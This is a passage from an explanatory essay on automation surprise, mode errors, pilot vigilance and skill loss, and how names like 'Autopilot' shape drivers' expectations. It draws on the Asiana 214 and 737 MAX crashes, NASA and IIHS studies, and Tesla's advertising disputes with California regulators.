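The automation had also surprised better pilots than the trainee. During a test flight, an FAA test pilot did not expect a Boeing 787, which has a similar autothrottle, to slow down in the same way. Claims Journal's *Asiana Crash Pilot Set Throttles He Didn’t Understand to Idle* (2013) dates this to 2010, and the Lincoln Daily News to 2011. Either way, US and European regulators had a warning well before the crash.

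Pilots learn much of how the autoflight system behaves by flying with it in service. William Bramble, one of the investigators in Rosenkrans' article, cited a 2012 study in which 60 per cent of pilots said they had not felt fully comfortable with their understanding of the system until they had flown it in service for about three months. They estimated that about 42 per cent of their learning came from flying in service rather than from the classroom. These figures rest on recollection, so they are imprecise. Flying in service teaches pilots what happens often, but it can leave them unprepared for what is rare. A pilot may use flight level change several times on one flight without harm, and each use teaches the pilot to expect that the automation will control the speed.

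### Mode errors and automation surprise

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots' use of cockpit automation from the early 1990s, called this kind of event an automation surprise. The aircraft does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they were relying on, and they cannot immediately explain it. Sarter and Woods found that pilots who handled routine flights well still had gaps in their knowledge of the automation's modes, which tended to show up in unusual situations with little time to think. Pilots' questions at such moments are now a standard quotation in the field: "what's it doing now, why is it doing it, how did I get here".

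Such a surprise can come from a mode error, in which a pilot takes an action that would suit one mode while the system is in another. At Asiana, flight level change would have given the trainee the descent he wanted if the altitude window had contained a lower number. The later switch to HOLD was harder to spot because he made it happen by moving the levers, not by selecting it. Designers have good reasons for such automatic changes, since without them the system would often oppose the pilot's inputs. But the changes mean that a crew can't keep track of the modes just by remembering which buttons they pressed.

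The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), written for the FAA, found mode selection errors in 27 per cent of the accidents reviewed and some gap in pilots' knowledge in over 40 per cent. The expert group behind it included regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, Sarter and Woods among them. The group chose accidents for what they might reveal about managing the flight path, so the percentages don't measure how likely a mode error is on an ordinary flight.

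The group also used notes from observers who rode in cockpits on normal flights. Mode handling contributed to more than 40 per cent of the cases in which observers rated a crew's use of automation as poor or marginal. Some airlines had responded to mode confusion by having pilots call out every mode change, but judging by the notes, this isn't enough. Crews who made all the required callouts and checks still became confused. Those who avoided confusion worked out beforehand what each selection would do and briefed each other on it in more detail than the rules required.

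This suggests that a better display alone may not correct a pilot's wrong model of the automation. The trainee could have read the word HOLD aloud without understanding what it implied. Still, reading it aloud might have prompted the instructor, an experienced 777 captain, to look at the speed.

### The 737 MAX: a function that nobody had mentioned

The trainee at San Francisco misunderstood a feature he knew of, but the crew of Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, had never been told about the function that brought their plane down. Boeing had added this function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the MAX handle like the previous 737. MCAS lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

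*Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, describes the flight as the pilots experienced it. A sensor on the left side was sending false data about the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. At liftoff, the captain's control column began to shake continuously, which is a stall warning. Other alerts showed that the left and right instruments disagreed, but not which side was correct. When the crew retracted the flaps, they unknowingly armed MCAS, which relied on the same faulty sensor and started to push the nose down.

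On a 737, pulling back on the column normally stops the stabiliser if a faulty autopilot is driving the nose down. Boeing disabled that cut-out while MCAS was active because MCAS could not have worked otherwise. The same pull on the column therefore stopped the autopilot from moving the stabiliser but had no effect on MCAS. An engineer with the full diagram could predict this, but it would have looked random to a pilot who didn't know which system was moving the tail.

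The captain coped through 21 activations, using a thumb switch after each push to bring the nose back up. He then asked the first officer to take over but didn't mention all this trimming. The first officer trimmed too little, and the aircraft dived into the sea. Under enormous stress, the captain had behaved like Norman's silent autopilot, handing his partner an aircraft that seemed to be in balance.

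Boeing and the regulators responded by telling pilots about MCAS. Five months later an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another failure involving MCAS. Barshi and colleagues write that this crew "supposedly" knew about the system and had refreshed their training on how to disable it. Much else differed between the two crashes, so comparing them is a poor test of whether telling pilots helped. But recognising a function while the column is shaking and several alarms are going off seems much harder than learning about it in a classroom.

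### Lapses of attention

The Asiana crew also failed to watch their airspeed. It was displayed in plain view, yet the instructor missed the low speed for about 17 seconds and the trainee for at least 24. Bramble traced much of this to the crew's wrong model of the automation, because people look where they expect something to change and the crew believed the autothrottle had the speed under control. They were also tired and very busy. In the last minute or so, they had to ask for their landing clearance, run a checklist and correct a steep descent.

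Attention can lapse when people have little to do, even when they hold no false beliefs. To test this, Stephen Casner of NASA and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler had 18 Boeing 747 pilots fly an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport in a full simulator (*Thoughts in Flight*, 2014). About every two minutes, the experimenter asked each pilot whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally (planning ahead, for instance) or something else.

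Automation is supposed to free pilots to think ahead, and it largely did. With the higher of two levels of automation, 56 per cent of pilots' answers reported thoughts about the wider flight, against 29 per cent with the lower level. Thoughts unrelated to the flight were about equally common at both levels. They varied more with how well the flight was going, making up 21 per cent of answers when the pilot was on course to meet the assigned altitudes and speeds, and 7 per cent when not. The comparison between levels is rough because pilots chose the level themselves and only 24 of the 144 answers came from the lower one.

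In their next experiment, reported in *Vigilance impossible* (2015), Casner and Schooler asked sixteen 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, to act as pilot monitoring while a colleague working for the experimenters flew. The pilots had to call out altitudes as the aircraft descended, a routine part of the job. Only one pilot made every call, and together they missed 35 of 142 (25 per cent), even with a researcher sitting behind them.

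Distractions caused many of the missed callouts. Pilots made 82 per cent of callouts when they had nothing else to do at the time, but 42 per cent when they were talking or operating equipment. These distractions are part of the job, which includes answering the radio.

The effect of daydreaming depended on the phase of flight. On arrivals, where one altitude follows directly on another, pilots who reported unrelated thoughts just after a callout was due had made only 68 per cent of the calls, compared with 91 per cent for those thinking about the flight. On approaches, pilots who reported unrelated thoughts had made 92 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the others. Approaches contain natural pauses while the crew wait for the next instruction, and pilots did most of their daydreaming then. They seem to have had some control over when their minds wandered, but not enough to prevent it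 when there were no pauses.

With the automation at its highest level, the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring do nearly the same work, since both mostly watch the equipment. Yet the same people reported unrelated thoughts in 21 per cent of answers as pilot flying and 41 per cent as pilot monitoring. Casner and Schooler suggest that being given the monitoring role may make a pilot feel less involved. The pilot flying still directed the automation, so the jobs were not identical, but they were similar enough to make the effect of the role hard to dismiss.

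Whether the other pilot used full automation or flew entirely by hand made no significant difference to how often the monitoring pilot had unrelated thoughts. The level of automation did make a significant difference when the sixteen pilots were flying the aircraft themselves. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), a companion paper from the same sessions, reports unrelated thoughts 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on and about 7 per cent with neither autopilot nor flight director. Together, the results suggest that a pilot's mind wanders when somebody or something else is flying, and that it may not matter much which. A captain who hands over to a first officer would then face some of the same risk as one who hands over to an autopilot.

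Each stretch of monitoring lasted only about 16 minutes, and a missed callout is much less serious than an accident. *Influence of Automation Over Mind Wandering*, a later paper, stresses that the sessions were short and that the monitoring experiment found no clear link between automation and daydreaming. Monitoring could well be worse during hours of cruise over an ocean, but these studies did not measure that.

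Airliners carry a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them which way to go. It was designed as a backup to the pilots' own lookout. After an exercise with a failed engine, the procedure leaves this system on a setting that gives no such instructions. Simulator instructors told the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group that when they then sent another aircraft towards the crew, the pilots commonly took no avoiding action, even when they could see it through the window. The instructors believed that training had conditioned pilots to wait for the system's instructions instead of acting on what they saw.

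### Lost skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic argument that automation erodes the human abilities it relies on. She was thinking mostly of industrial plants but included some examples from aircraft.

Her argument starts with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the automation and take over when it fails. But physical skills deteriorate without use. After years of monitoring, an expert who takes over may perform like a beginner, overcorrecting and unable to tell whether the problem is in the process or in his own actions. He also needs more skill than when he controlled the plant all the time, because he now takes over only when something has gone wrong.

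Knowledge also fades without practice, since people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, but someone monitoring an automated plant doesn't have that time in an emergency.

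Watching is also hard. She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. The designer can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions as they are made and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

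Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human, may require the greatest investment in training. She also passed on a worry that the people monitoring automation in her day were relying on skills they had learned by hand, which their successors would never acquire.

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested part of this with the sixteen pilots from the monitoring study. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and flight director off. The pilots had nevertheless kept most of their hand-flying skill. When flying an arrival with neither aid, they left the assigned course in one case out of 48. They had more trouble keeping to assigned speeds, especially when they had to break off a landing and climb away, where they strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions. The researchers described these skills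 as generally rusty.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with manual flight. They next had to navigate with older radio equipment and without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route and moves on to each new leg. They could still tune and operate the radios, but they lost track of where they were in the procedure. Seven of the sixteen misjudged where they should abandon the approach, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. One pilot made none of the recorded errors.

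The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for instrument failures and then made instruments fail. Almost every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many did not go on to find out what. When an altimeter was faulty, 11 of the 16 pilots compared it with the others in the cockpit, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude. When all the airspeed indicators were wrong, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Half of them set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

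Pilots who daydreamed more in the simulator made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues read this as support for the idea that pilots keep their mental skills by following along while the automation works, and lose them if they "set it and forget it". The idea may be right, but sixteen people is a small sample, and a pilot who concentrates poorly might daydream more and make more mistakes without having lost any skill. Casner and colleagues also had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they inferred the decline. Their inference agrees with a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after a four-month break. Their hand-eye skills mostly survived, but their memory for procedures and their mental calculation had clearly declined.

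Bainbridge was therefore more accurate about pilots' knowledge than about their manual skills, at least for pilots who first learned to fly by hand. Daily monitoring didn't preserve the skills that monitoring requires, and a pilot who has stopped tracking the route can't easily tell when the computer has it wrong.

Asiana 214 fits this quite closely. The airline's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. A former Asiana 777 captain told investigators it was hard to get pilots there to land by hand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilot says landing was ‘very stressful’ before crash*. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft to the runway was unavailable that day, and the trainee had never landed a 777 without it outside the simulator. He had to plan the descent in his head, which is the kind of skill that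 fades, and he did it badly before he had touched any of the modes that later confused him.

He also made a handling error. After disconnecting the autopilot, he did not trim the aircraft, which means adjusting it to hold its attitude without pressure on the column. He was therefore already pulling with 15 or 20 pounds of force at the correct speed, which made the few extra pounds hard to feel as the speed fell. The error may have come from habit more than lost skill, since he had previously flown an Airbus that he did not trim by hand. The NTSB concluded that with more manual flying in training, he would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. If so, better manual skill would have saved the flight even though he misunderstood the autothrottle.

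### The accident rate

Automation has also made flying safer, according to the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group. In 2013, when the commercial accident rate was the lowest it had ever been, the group credited automated systems with a significant part in the improvement, along with better training, procedures and safety data. Because all of these improved over the same decades, we can't tell from the falling accident rate how much each contributed. The benefit is clearer in individual cases. When a US Airways flight lost both engines over New York in 2009 and came down on the Hudson, an automatic protection against flying at too steep an angle helped the crew.

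The group found pilots overconfident in the automation in roughly a quarter of the accidents it reviewed, and "out of the control loop" and unprepared to take over in more than half. In its view, these crews had in effect delegated authority to the equipment. Both figures can be correct even if passengers are much safer than they were before the equipment existed. As automation prevents other kinds of crash, those that involve confusion about automation will make up a larger share of the rest, even if such confusion never becomes more common.

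Accident reports also make ordinary behaviour look reckless. Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon the landing at 500 feet, because the engines were at idle and the descent was too steep. In the group's data from normal flights, crews climbed away from only 3 per cent of such unstable approaches. The other 97 per cent ended in safe landings, though about one in ten of those exceeded some limit, such as touching down a little far along the runway. Pilots who continue have therefore usually learned from experience that it works. Most crews also skip some required cross-checks of the flight computer, with no ill effect, because its data are nearly always right.

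Pilots account for part of the good safety record. Observers noted an aircraft malfunction on about 20 per cent of normal flights, and nearly all of those flights ended uneventfully. The group found that pilots regularly deal with risks that the equipment does not, and that the aviation system depends on them to do so. Investigators report at length on a crew that misreads a mode and crashes, but few databases record crews that catch the mistake in time.

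## Does a name such as "Autopilot" change what drivers think a car can do?

Airline pilots train on a type of aircraft before they carry passengers in it, yet the Asiana trainee still misunderstood his autothrottle. Drivers need no such training, so someone can buy a car with a Level 2 system and switch it on during the drive home, knowing little about it except its name. If a role analogy can mislead anyone, it should mislead a driver like this.

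### What drivers infer from the name alone

In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers by telephone. Each driver answered questions about two system names, drawn at random from five then on the market: Autopilot (Tesla), Super Cruise (Cadillac), ProPILOT Assist (Nissan), Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) and Traffic Jam Assist (Audi and Acura). All five are Level 2 systems, so drivers have to watch the road the whole time they use them. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), interviewers told the drivers the system names, but not the makes of car or what the systems did. They then asked whether it would be safe to do various things while the system was on.

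Forty-eight per cent of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with no more than 33 per cent for any other name. Substantially more people also thought it safe with Autopilot to look at the scenery, read a book, talk on a cellphone or text. Six per cent thought they could take a nap with Autopilot, compared with 3 per cent for the other systems. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020), the journal article on the survey, reports that more people considered each listed behaviour safe with Autopilot than with any of the other four names, and that responses to those four differed less from one another.

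Each name was randomly assigned to about 800 people, so a gap of 15 points is good evidence that the name changed their answers. The reason is less clear. Many drivers must have heard of Tesla's Autopilot by 2018, and the name may have reminded them more of Tesla's reputation for advanced cars than of aviation. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist also borrows from aviation, but the answers for it were similar to those for the remaining names. Perhaps "Assist" offset the effect of "pilot", or perhaps people had heard less about Nissan's system. A survey of real product names can't separate these explanations, and an invented name would have been a cleaner test.

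Respondents overestimated Autopilot and underestimated Super Cruise. Tesla's manual describes Autopilot's steering as a hands-on feature, so the 48 per cent who thought it was safe to let go of the wheel were mistaken. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving, with a camera to check that drivers are looking ahead, yet at most a third thought letting go was safe. Its name sounds like an improved cruise control, which most drivers have used with their hands on the wheel. This second mistake is much less dangerous, but it suggests that people were guessing from the names in both cases.

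Other surveys agree that names affect expectations. For *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, Nees asked an online sample of drivers to rate 13 terms on a scale from 1 (the human driver is entirely responsible) to 7 (the vehicle is). They gave separate ratings for steering, for accelerating and braking, and for monitoring. This is better than asking whether a car "drives itself", because a Level 2 system does much of the steering, accelerating and braking but leaves all the monitoring to the driver. In several cases the ratings did not match the terms' technical definitions. *What's in a Name* (Abraham, Reimer and colleagues, 2017) also surveyed people online about how much automation they expected from the names of driver assistance features. Later researchers cite Nees as finding that consumers associate Autopilot with more automation than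 other Level 2 brand names, and Abraham and colleagues as finding that a name can change how people expect driver and system to share responsibility.

The most quotable figure is weaker evidence. The American motoring organisation AAA reported in a press release, *What's In A Name?* (2018), that 40 per cent of Americans expected systems "with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist" to be able to drive the car by themselves. That expectation was wrong. AAA tested four such cars on a closed course, and when a vehicle in front changed lanes to reveal a stationary one, three of the four needed the driver to step in to avoid a crash. But AAA gave no figure for a plainer name, so we can't tell how many of the 40 per cent would have expected the same from a system called Lane and Speed Support.

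Some drivers would probably overestimate a driving system even if it were described accurately and had no name such as "Autopilot". Researchers in Washington, DC deliberately left out any product name when they advertised for volunteers to try a car that could control its own speed and keep to its lane without the driver's hands or feet. Many of those who turned up still expected the car to do more of the driving than it could, though this is the impression of the staff who met them, not a measurement.

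### AutonoDrive and DriveAssist

Those volunteers took part in the most informative experiment on the subject. For *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Singer and Jenness (2020) had 90 people drive the same Cadillac, equipped with Super Cruise. None had driven a car with a Level 2 system before. The researchers covered the logos and gave the system one of two invented names. Half the drivers learned about "DriveAssist", in training that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The others learned about "AutonoDrive", in training that stressed what it could do and how much work it would save them. Both groups received the same accurate safety information.

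Within each group, a third read a glossy quick-start guide, a third watched a video and a third rode along while a researcher demonstrated the system on a motorway. They then filled in a questionnaire, drove about 31 miles on a quiet toll road near Washington with a researcher beside them, and filled in a second questionnaire.

The name and the training made no difference to whether participants knew the basic rule. Of the 90 participants, 88 chose the right answer when asked what the driver must do while the system is on. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, but had to pay attention to the road and be ready to take over at all times.

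The groups had very different expectations of what the car would do by itself. One set of questions described 18 driving situations, such as passing through a tollbooth with a 10 mph limit, and asked whether the system would control the car successfully without help. The AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that it would in seven of them. Another set described eight possible collisions, including a deer walking towards the lane and a car alongside starting to move over. The AutonoDrive group was more confident in all eight cases that the car would act in time, though in most of them it probably wouldn't have. This group was also more willing to eat, use a handheld or hands-free phone, or drive faster than usual with the system on.

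With this many comparisons, one or two would probably have come out significant by chance. But chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, because the AutonoDrive group also leaned towards more confidence in all 11 driving situations where the difference wasn't significant.

| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| *Before the drive* | | |
| Knew that the system needs visible lane lines | 96% | 76% |
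| *During the drive* | | |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel, early in the drive | 61% | 81% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel, all samples | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals, all samples | 54% | 70% |
| *After the drive* | | |
| Knew that the system does not respond to cars at the sides | 84% | 44% |
| Knew that the system does not respond to cars behind | 89% | 69% |
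| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it is | 11% | 42% |

The difference in hand position shows that the training affected what people did as well as what they wrote on a form. It doesn't show that they drove badly, since this system permits hands-free driving. The handover near the far end of the route was closer to a test of safety. There the car always reached the edge of its mapped area and returned control with a beep and a flashing red light. About a fifth of drivers took more than four seconds to grasp the wheel, during which a car at 60 miles an hour covers roughly 350 feet. In the AutonoDrive group, 23 per cent took over five seconds, against 6 per cent in the other group, but the statistical test, which used a four-second limit, found no significant effect of the branding. Some drivers may also have been waiting for the researcher beside them to speak, and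 the researcher often cut the longest delays short by telling them to take the wheel.

Singer and Jenness had predicted that driving the car would bring the two groups' beliefs closer together, and to some extent it did. After the drive, the groups differed significantly on five of the 18 driving situations and three of the eight collisions. But on the collisions they converged in the wrong direction, because the AutonoDrive group's answers did not change significantly while the DriveAssist group became more confident in five of the eight. Similarly, the share of the DriveAssist group who wrongly thought the system would slow down for a tight curve taken with the speed set too high rose from 27 per cent before the drive to 62 per cent after it.

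The drivers had spent half an hour on a straight, quiet road in good weather, and the system had mostly worked. They seem to have extended their good impression to situations they hadn't met, such as deer or tight curves. Pilots who learn how their automation works while flying in service run the same risk. Two earlier studies that Singer and Jenness describe fit the same explanation. In a simulator experiment, Beggiato and Krems gave 51 people either an accurate description of adaptive cruise control, one that left out its potential problems, or one that added problems it didn't have. Their beliefs became more accurate over three drives, and the people whose description had left out the problems ended up trusting the system least. In a later study, 15 people drove the same real-world route ten times over two months. The limits they had learned about in training tended to drop out of their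 mental models if they never ran into them.

The experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the name, as Singer and Jenness acknowledge, because they varied almost everything else in the training too. The DriveAssist guide had a photograph of a driver with hands in the lap, near the wheel. In the AutonoDrive guide, the driver was smiling, with both hands behind the head. The AutonoDrive video showed the driver unscrewing a water bottle with both hands, and its energetic narrator rushed through the limitations in a flat voice. In the live demonstration, the AutonoDrive researcher raised his hands dramatically from the wheel and personally vouched for the system. At least some of this probably had an effect. To isolate the name, the researchers would have needed two more groups, one that learned about AutonoDrive from the cautious materials and one that learned about DriveAssist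 from the enthusiastic ones.

Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may influence people even when they recognise that it is misleading, because 42 per cent of the AutonoDrive group said that the name oversold the system, yet the group still overestimated it. They may be right, but these figures don't establish it, since the people who said the name oversold the system may not be the ones who overestimated it. The other 58 per cent could account for much of the difference.

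The experiment is strong evidence about the effect of marketing as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the name. Buyers normally see a name alongside other marketing that fits it. For example, a company that calls its product AutonoDrive is unlikely to illustrate it with a worried-looking driver.

### Tesla's defence of the name

Tesla long maintained that "Autopilot" refers to the equipment in aeroplanes, which does much of the work and still needs a pilot. Taken seriously, this is an argument that the name is a safety message. It needs three premises:

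1. In an aircraft, the pilots remain responsible while the autopilot flies, and have to monitor it.
2. Car buyers understand "Autopilot" in this sense.
3. The car needs the same kind of monitoring from its driver as the autopilot needs from its pilots.

If all three hold, the name tells buyers to stay responsible and keep watching.

The first premise is true, as the FAA's rules and guidance show, but the second is doubtful. Pilots learn their duties from training, procedures and checks rather than from the word "autopilot", and ordinary drivers have had none of these. Drivers know the word from everyday English, in which doing something "on autopilot" means doing it without thinking. In a 2017 comment on a fatal Tesla crash, NTSB member Christopher Hart raised the concern that drivers might conclude from the name that they need not pay attention because the autopilot is doing everything.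 The IIHS survey supports him. If people generally understood the name as pilots do, "Autopilot" should have made them at least as cautious as "Driving Assistant Plus" did, but it did not.

The people in the survey may, however, have known that an aircraft's autopilot needs supervision and that pilots take their hands off the controls while it is on. If so, "hands off" would be the correct inference from the analogy. This might explain many of the 48 per cent, but not the people who would read a book or take a nap. A direct test would ask drivers what an aircraft's autopilot requires of its pilots and compare those answers with their answers about the car.

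This reply also points to a problem with the third premise that would remain even if every buyer were a pilot. During cruise, a pilot with the autopilot on can study a chart, run through a checklist or talk on the radio as part of the job. The captain of China Airlines 006 had more than three minutes to deal with his failing engine. A driver on a busy road may have a few seconds, and looking down at a map can use them up. So a buyer who understood the aviation term exactly, and monitored the car as attentively as a pilot monitors an autopilot at 35,000 feet, might still watch the road too little. The analogy correctly implies that the human remains responsible, but it is a poor guide to how closely the human has to watch.

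### The California case

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses carmakers and dealers, and can suspend their licences for misleading advertising. It started investigating Tesla's marketing in 2021 and filed accusations in November 2023. The accusations concerned the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" (a more advanced package, also Level 2), and a marketing claim that the system was designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reported that an administrative judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2024, without ruling on its merits.

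The hearing took place on 21–25 July 2025. Trellis' *California DMV Seeks Suspension of Tesla's Licenses Over Self-Driving Claims* reported that the DMV planned to call two witnesses, the officer who supervised its investigation and a legal expert on an SAE committee for automated driving standards. The DMV also argued that disclaimers and fine print could not protect Tesla if its most prominent terms misled the public. Tesla argued that the DMV had taken statements out of context and ignored its repeated warnings to drivers. Jacobs' *California threatens to halt Tesla sales over Autopilot marketing* reported that Tesla also claimed its marketing was constitutionally protected free speech.

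The judge, whom InsideEVs names as Juliet E. Cox, issued a proposed decision on 20 November. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* quotes her reasoning, though the site is openly hostile to Tesla's marketing. She called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". She did not find "Autopilot" unambiguously false, but placed it in "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers while keeping some deniability about what was meant. She found that a reasonable person could believe that a car on Autopilot does not need the driver's constant, undivided attention.

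The judge directly answered the defence from aviation in her finding about Autopilot. She accepted that the word has an innocent meaning but held that this isn't enough, because a reasonable buyer could take the other one. On Full Self-Driving, Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally, and that the sentence about trips with no action required was a statement of future intent. The judge pointed out that Tesla had written it in the present tense. Tesla's two defences required buyers to take "Autopilot" in its strict technical sense but not to take "Full Self-Driving" literally. In both cases, buyers would have needed to know already what the car could do.

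The DMV, which had brought the accusations and by law also reviews the judge's proposal, adopted her findings on 16 December 2025. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and to sell cars for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

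Tesla dropped Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026. On 17 February, the California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that the company had stopped using the term in its California marketing and would keep its licences.

By then Tesla had also sued. Its complaint, dated 13 February, asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to set the order aside on the grounds that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled the company a false advertiser (quoted in Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Tesla wants to use both names again. According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*, Tesla argued that the DMV had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016, and that the DMV never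 proved that consumers were actually confused about whether the cars could drive safely without a human at the wheel. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* reports that Tesla also told the court nobody could have bought or used either system "without seeing clear and repeated statements" that it does not make the car autonomous. News outlets had reported no ruling on the suit by early December 2026.

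The judge and Tesla could both be right, because they are partly answering different questions. She asked whether a reasonable person could draw the wrong conclusion from the name, while Tesla says nobody has shown that its customers did. The IIHS survey supports the judge's position considerably, because it measures what ordinary people take the name to mean, but it provides little evidence about Tesla's customers.

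Electrek reports that Tesla's own polling expert in the DMV case found that the names left roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems could do. If that is accurate, it badly damages Tesla's claim. But the report comes from a critic and doesn't give the poll's questions, and "at least partly confused" could cover anything from expecting to be able to sleep at the wheel to being unsure about lane changes.

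In July 2020, a Munich court had already reached a conclusion much like California's. A German association that polices unfair competition had sued over several phrases in Tesla's advertising, including "Autopilot", and the court found that they misled buyers into thinking the car could drive itself. Tesla appealed. heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla still sells cars in Europe with packages called Standard Autopilot and Enhanced Autopilot. InsideEVs adds that Tesla has defeated such allegations in some countries but not in China. Regulators have evidently not settled on one view of the word, as one would expect of an ambiguous term.

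### What buyers see besides the name

In a separate federal suit, buyers of the Full Self-Driving package in California claim that Tesla misled them by stating that its cars already had the hardware needed for full self-driving. To sue as a group, they had to show that they had all been exposed to the statement. In August 2025 a district judge let them proceed. Tesla has no independent dealers, and she found that its web page on Autopilot was typically the only written source on the features and how they worked. The legal commentary *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025) quotes her inference that almost everyone spending thousands of dollars on such a package would have read the page.

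The appeals court disagreed on 16 October 2026. The panel noted that buyers could complete a purchase without visiting the Autopilot page, so the judge could not assume that all of them had seen the claim, according to *Tesla Wins Round In FSD False-Ad Suit As Court Tosses Class Certification* (Vadum, 2026). The panel did not decide whether the claim was misleading. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the buyers have since asked the full court to reconsider.

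Tesla benefited in one court from a finding that buyers might never have opened its main page about the system, while in the other it insists that no buyer could have missed the warnings. These positions are compatible, because a warning can also appear at checkout or on the car's screen, but they show how little anyone knows about what a given buyer read. The appeals panel contrasted Tesla's hardware claim with a statement on a product label, which every purchaser has in front of them. A product's name is much closer to a label, and it may be the one piece of Tesla's marketing that reached every buyer.

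Singer and Jenness's experiment is the best guide to what buyers understand after reading the warnings, although its drivers weren't Tesla owners. After clear and accurate training, nearly everyone knew that the driver must keep paying attention, even when the system's name was chosen to suggest autonomy. The result gives Tesla some support, because if its warnings are as clear and frequent as the company claims, most owners probably know the rule.

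Knowing the rule did not give these drivers an accurate understanding of what the car could do, however. More than half of the AutonoDrive group ended the day believing that the car would respond to vehicles beside it, though they had been told otherwise. An owner with the same belief might know the warnings, agree that she has to supervise, and watch the traffic ahead, where she thinks the danger is. If a van in the next lane began to drift towards her, she might still wait a second or two for the car to react. The statement that the system "does not make the vehicle autonomous" is true, but it doesn't explain that the car won't respond to the van.

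Owners also have months of experience, which most people in the telephone survey lacked. Experience probably corrects mistaken beliefs the name created about limits that drivers meet often, such as faded lane markings on the way to work. But the rise in confidence after half an hour on a toll road suggests that it reinforces mistaken beliefs about rare dangers.

IIHS later surveyed about 200 owners of each of three systems, and the results did not match the ranking by name. Vice reported that 53 per cent of Super Cruise owners were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42 per cent of Autopilot owners and 12 per cent of ProPILOT Assist owners. In the telephone survey, far fewer people had trusted Super Cruise than Autopilot with their hands off the wheel. If names were the main influence on what owners think, Autopilot owners should have been the most comfortable.

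Owners are most likely responding mainly to what the car does. Super Cruise lets them drive for miles without touching the wheel, which feels a lot like being driven. When NHTSA, the US federal road safety agency, investigated crashes involving Autopilot, it similarly attributed drivers' greater confidence in the system to how much control it took and how easily it engaged, neither of which depends on the name. Each car may also attract different kinds of buyers, and owners can be comfortable treating a car as self-driving without believing that it is.

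This evidence does not rule out an effect of the name. An owner's 42 per cent might have been 35 under a plainer name, and a survey of people who all bought the same product under the same name could not detect the difference. The name may also have had its effect earlier, by attracting buyers who wanted a car that drives itself or by encouraging them to try driving hands-free in the first week. If nothing went wrong, that experience would then sustain the belief, whatever the car's system was called.

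To find out, researchers would have to give owners the same car and manual, randomly vary the system's name, and follow the owners for months. A carmaker could do this fairly cheaply, since the name appears mostly on screens and in documents. California's order has produced only a rough substitute for this experiment. Tesla now sells cars without the Autopilot name in North America and with it in Europe, so researchers could compare what new owners in the two places believe. But Tesla changed its packages and prices in North America at about the same time, and European drivers face different rules and roads, so the name would be only one of several possible causes of any difference.

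## Do wrong expectations make drivers supervise badly?

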